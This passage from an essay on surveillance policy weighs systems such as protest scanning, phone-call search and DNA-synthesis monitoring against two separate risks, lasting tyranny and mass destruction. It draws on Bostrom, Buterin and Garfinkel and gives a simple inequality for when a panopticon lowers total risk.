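Bostrom and Buterin could agree on every fact about the panopticon and still disagree about whether it increases risk, if Bostrom meant the risk of mass destruction and Buterin meant the risk of tyranny. A capability can increase one of these risks and reduce the other, so the label "risk-increasing" is incomplete unless it names the risk. A classification therefore needs at least two entries for each system. The entries below are rough judgements.

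| System | Risk of lasting tyranny | Risk of mass destruction by a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Live captions | No real change | No real change |
| Protest scan | Raises it | No real change |
| Phone-call search | Raises it | May lower it slightly |
| Resident files | Raises it | May lower it slightly |
| Three-bank search with split keys | Raises it slightly | No real change |
| Close monitoring of companies that make DNA to order | No real change | Lowers it |
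| High-tech panopticon | Raises it greatly | Lowers it greatly, if an easy weapon appears |

Phone-call search is rated only "slightly" because careful plotters can stay off the phone. The bank search gets no credit in the last column because it finds people after the crime.

Several of the rows need no weighing. The protest scan has a bad entry and nothing to set against it, so a seller who says that it "reduces risk" has to name a risk that it reduces. The panopticon does need weighing. If lasting tyranny and mass destruction are equally bad, it lowers the total risk only when

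v × s > t

where *v* is the chance that an easy weapon appears, *s* is the share of such disasters that the system would prevent, and *t* is the chance of tyranny that it adds. With *v* at 10% and *s* at 50%, it is worth building only if it adds less than five percentage points to the chance of tyranny. With *v* at 1%, the limit is half a point. Nobody knows *v*, and the Chinese evidence suggests that *t* is not small.

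Two entries may not be enough either, because surveillance could also affect war. Garfinkel hopes that privacy-preserving monitoring could help countries verify arms agreements without exposing their secrets, which would make war less likely. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on modern governments' power to tax, conscript and persuade their people, so better domestic control could make war worse.

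The DNA row comes from one of Bostrom's more modest suggestions. A few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, instead of anybody being able to buy a machine that makes it. He warns that measures like this address only some possible disasters. But this one would require monitoring a handful of laboratories instead of eight billion people, and it needs no progress in transcription or in recognising faces and gaits.
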